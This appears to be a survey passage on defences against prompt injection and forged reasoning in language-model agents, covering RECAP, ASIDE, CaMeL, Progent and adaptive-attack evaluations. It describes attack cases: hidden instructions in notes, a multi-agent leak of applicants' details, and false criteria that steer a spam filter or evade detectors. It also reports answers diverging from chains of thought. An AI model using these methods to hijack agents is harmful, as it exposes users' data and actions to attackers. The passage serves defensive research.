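Ye and colleagues object to defences that train a model to distrust text that sounds like reasoning. A model that can't identify the source of such text must also distrust its own chain of thought. They expect three problems. Attackers can keep rewording forged reasoning until it no longer looks suspicious. The model has to use some of its capacity to check whether its own reasoning is genuine. And because the model no longer always acts on its own conclusions, its chain of thought becomes a less reliable explanation of what it does.

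RECAP's results are reassuring about the second problem. The 14B model wrote about as many tokens in total as it did after ordinary training, did no worse at mathematics, and didn't refuse more harmless requests. Token counts don't measure how much of the computation behind each token goes into suspicion, but any computation diverted this way was too little to affect the scores.

RECAP training did make models question their own reasoning more often. On jailbreaks with no planted text, RECAP models reconsidered in 74.2% of chains, compared with 43.9% for models given ordinary training. On requests with a planted opening, 69% of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own text. Ye and colleagues' argument implies that this would happen, but it isn't obviously a fault. A self-check is meant to question earlier reasoning, and a model that never did so couldn't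 correct its own mistakes either.

The third problem, that a model's answer can contradict its chain of reasoning, is harder to dismiss. When Peng and colleagues replaced the whole chain with one that argued for a harmful answer, the model still answered safely at least 96% of the time. That was the right outcome, but anyone relying on the chain would have predicted the opposite. The same mismatch already occurred in 70–73% of cases after ordinary training, and RECAP made it more common. The researchers didn't measure whether answers also depart from unaltered chains. Editing and disclosure tests before and after RECAP training could settle that.

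The first problem also remains open. RECAP used planted openings that were fixed before training began, all of them in the model's real chain of thought. Ye and colleagues put their forgeries in user messages and web pages, where RECAP is untested. No one has shown that it works on a frontier model either. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were worse at abandoning some kinds of planted thought, so the results from 8B and 14B models may not carry over to them.

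### Marking the source inside the model

A model that could reliably tell where text came from could trust its own reasoning and still doubt a web page. One approach is to have the model learn this distinction from examples, as StruQ and SecAlign do. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved markers and trains the model to follow only commands in the instruction section. SecAlign shows the model pairs of responses to the same injection and trains it to prefer the one that ignores the injected command.

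Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, build the distinction into the model's input. In a standard model, each token starts as the same list of numbers, its embedding, wherever it appears. The model has to infer from context whether the token belongs to an instruction. ASIDE divides the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

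Since a × (−b) + b × a = 0, the data version of a token lies at right angles to the instruction version. The rotation doesn't change the embedding's length, and the model only has to learn how to use the signal. The software that assembles the prompt selects which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't change a token's status by writing a fake marker.

The researchers trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks, and compared ASIDE with markers and a prompt that explained them. To score separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either section and checked whether the model obeyed it in the instruction section and ignored it in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points, mostly without making the models less useful. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of prompt injections, but only from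 45% to 36% on another. An earlier method that adds a learned vector to each data token, instead of rotating it, did little better than the markers.

ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could mark other roles, which might separate a model's real reasoning from a forgery, but they leave this to later work. The method also depends on the software correctly identifying which text is data. That is easy for an email program but harder for a chatbot when a user pastes in a document along with a question.

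Separating instructions from data also has a theoretical limit. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that a model can't perfectly prevent prompt injection if instructions and data share the same embeddings and nothing enforces their separation. Part of the argument concerns attention, which lets untrusted text into the computation that decides what the model does, and ASIDE leaves attention shared even though it changes the embeddings. Even perfect separation wouldn't be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the arguments an agent passes to its tools even if the agent follows no outside instructions.

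### Limiting what hostile text can cause

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes for granted that hostile text may fool a model. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a program to carry out the task.
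2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an outside document, such as a summary, a quarantined model reads the document and returns a value. This model can't use the agent's tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those labels with the developer's policies and blocks the call if they forbid it.

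Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, and the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a stranger. The privileged model wrote the program before the agent opened the notes, and the program sends a single message to the colleague. The hidden instruction may corrupt the summary, but it doesn't change who receives it.

CaMeL protects the self-check that matters most for actions. The privileged model's chain contains no hostile text, so a web page cannot lead it to conclude that an upload is allowed. An attacker can still steer the quarantined model's chain or fill it with needless work, so the operator still needs to limit its length. CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

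The protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL with three agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a member of staff. A database entry contained a hostile instruction. The first two agents handled it as data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent's privileged model treated that request as coming from its user and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

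Their fix gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. They tested 949 attacks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with the two channels. These were fixed attacks, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

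### What the limits cost

The privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so CaMeL agents fail at tasks that other agents complete. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. The separate channels lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's results in advance, since the privileged model can't look at a result and adjust.

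*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. Two later designs, Progent and ROPE, each reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points. Progent restricts an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it traces back to the user. DRIFT also restricts tool calls but has a language model judge some instructions as it runs, and it cut Claude Haiku 4.5's task success from 70.2% to 45.6%.

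Loss of usefulness is hardest to avoid when the user leaves decisions to outside text. Ma and colleagues distinguish requests that specify everything, requests such as "pay the bill in this file", and requests to do whatever is on a to-do list at some web address. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on the last kind, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the others. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at 11% or below for every kind of request. But on many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT gave the agent only tools that read information, so it could neither send money to an attacker nor pay a genuine bill on the list.

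### A false rule needs no new action

In a spam filter built on CaMeL, the program asks the quarantined model whether each email is spam and moves the ones that are. A spam email can supply a false definition of spam, so that the quarantined model answers "no" and the program leaves the email in the inbox. Every step follows the plan and no tool call breaks a policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Untrusted text can't add a step to the program, but it can determine which existing steps the program takes, and CaMeL's guarantee allows that.

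The interpreter's labels would record that the verdict depended on the email, so a policy could require a person to approve the verdict. But every verdict about an email depends on that email, so the person would have to approve them all. This is practical for a few large payments, but it defeats the purpose of a spam filter.

Marking the source has a similar limit, because the false definition is in data the model has to use to reach a verdict. StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to ignore commands but not false criteria, which may be why false criteria still worked more than half the time on spam. RECAP and GASP could in principle include planted criteria and reward the correct verdict, but neither did. This training would also work only for tasks with a known right answer, and an operator's own definition of spam may differ from the one in the training data.

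Liu and colleagues found that, on all three of their tasks, a model paid less attention to its original instruction when the input contained false criteria. The drop was smaller than with conventional injections but still large enough to distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones. An operator needs access to the model's internals to measure this drop, and the attackers in the test weren't trying to avoid it. A simpler measure is for the operator to state the criteria, so that the model doesn't have to take them from the email. Liu and colleagues gave their models short instructions, so it isn't known how much a detailed definition would help.

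### Attackers who know what they face

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradients and a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Ma and colleagues used an attacker that needed fewer resources, a language model that had six rounds to improve each injection and learned only whether it had worked.

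| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the source of text in the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore commands in data | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Removes injected instructions from data | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
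| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's tool calls | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

The last three rows are for GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard did worse in Nasr and colleagues' test, where 71% of attacks succeeded, probably in part because the attacker could see the filter's confidence score. A defence can look sound on a fixed test because it recognises the particular attacks in that test. Restrictions on tool calls are harder to bypass because they don't depend on how the attack is worded.

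Data Sentinel, one of the defeated defences, shows why false criteria should have their own adaptive test. It instructs a separate model to repeat a secret while ignoring the input, and treats the input as hostile if the model fails. The attacker got past this check and still changed the main model's task from judging sentiment to detecting spam by redefining the task's terms. Nasr and colleagues note that such redefinitions could be very hard to detect.

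People are still better attackers than the automated methods. On a selection of the same scenarios, the contestants as a group succeeded every time, compared with 69% of the time for automated search. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend giving human testers full details of the defence. They also warn that a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove it secure.

RECAP, GASP, ASIDE and CaMeL weren't among the 12. Peng and colleagues tried a standard optimisation attack that uses the model's internals, and the RECAP model gave safe answers 88.1% of the time. But Nasr and colleagues consider such ready-made attacks too weak a test unless someone adapts them to the defence. They also say that, for image models, training produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks improved along with the model. GASP's polluter improves in this way, but it learns to plant errors in arithmetic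 rather than to defeat a permission check.
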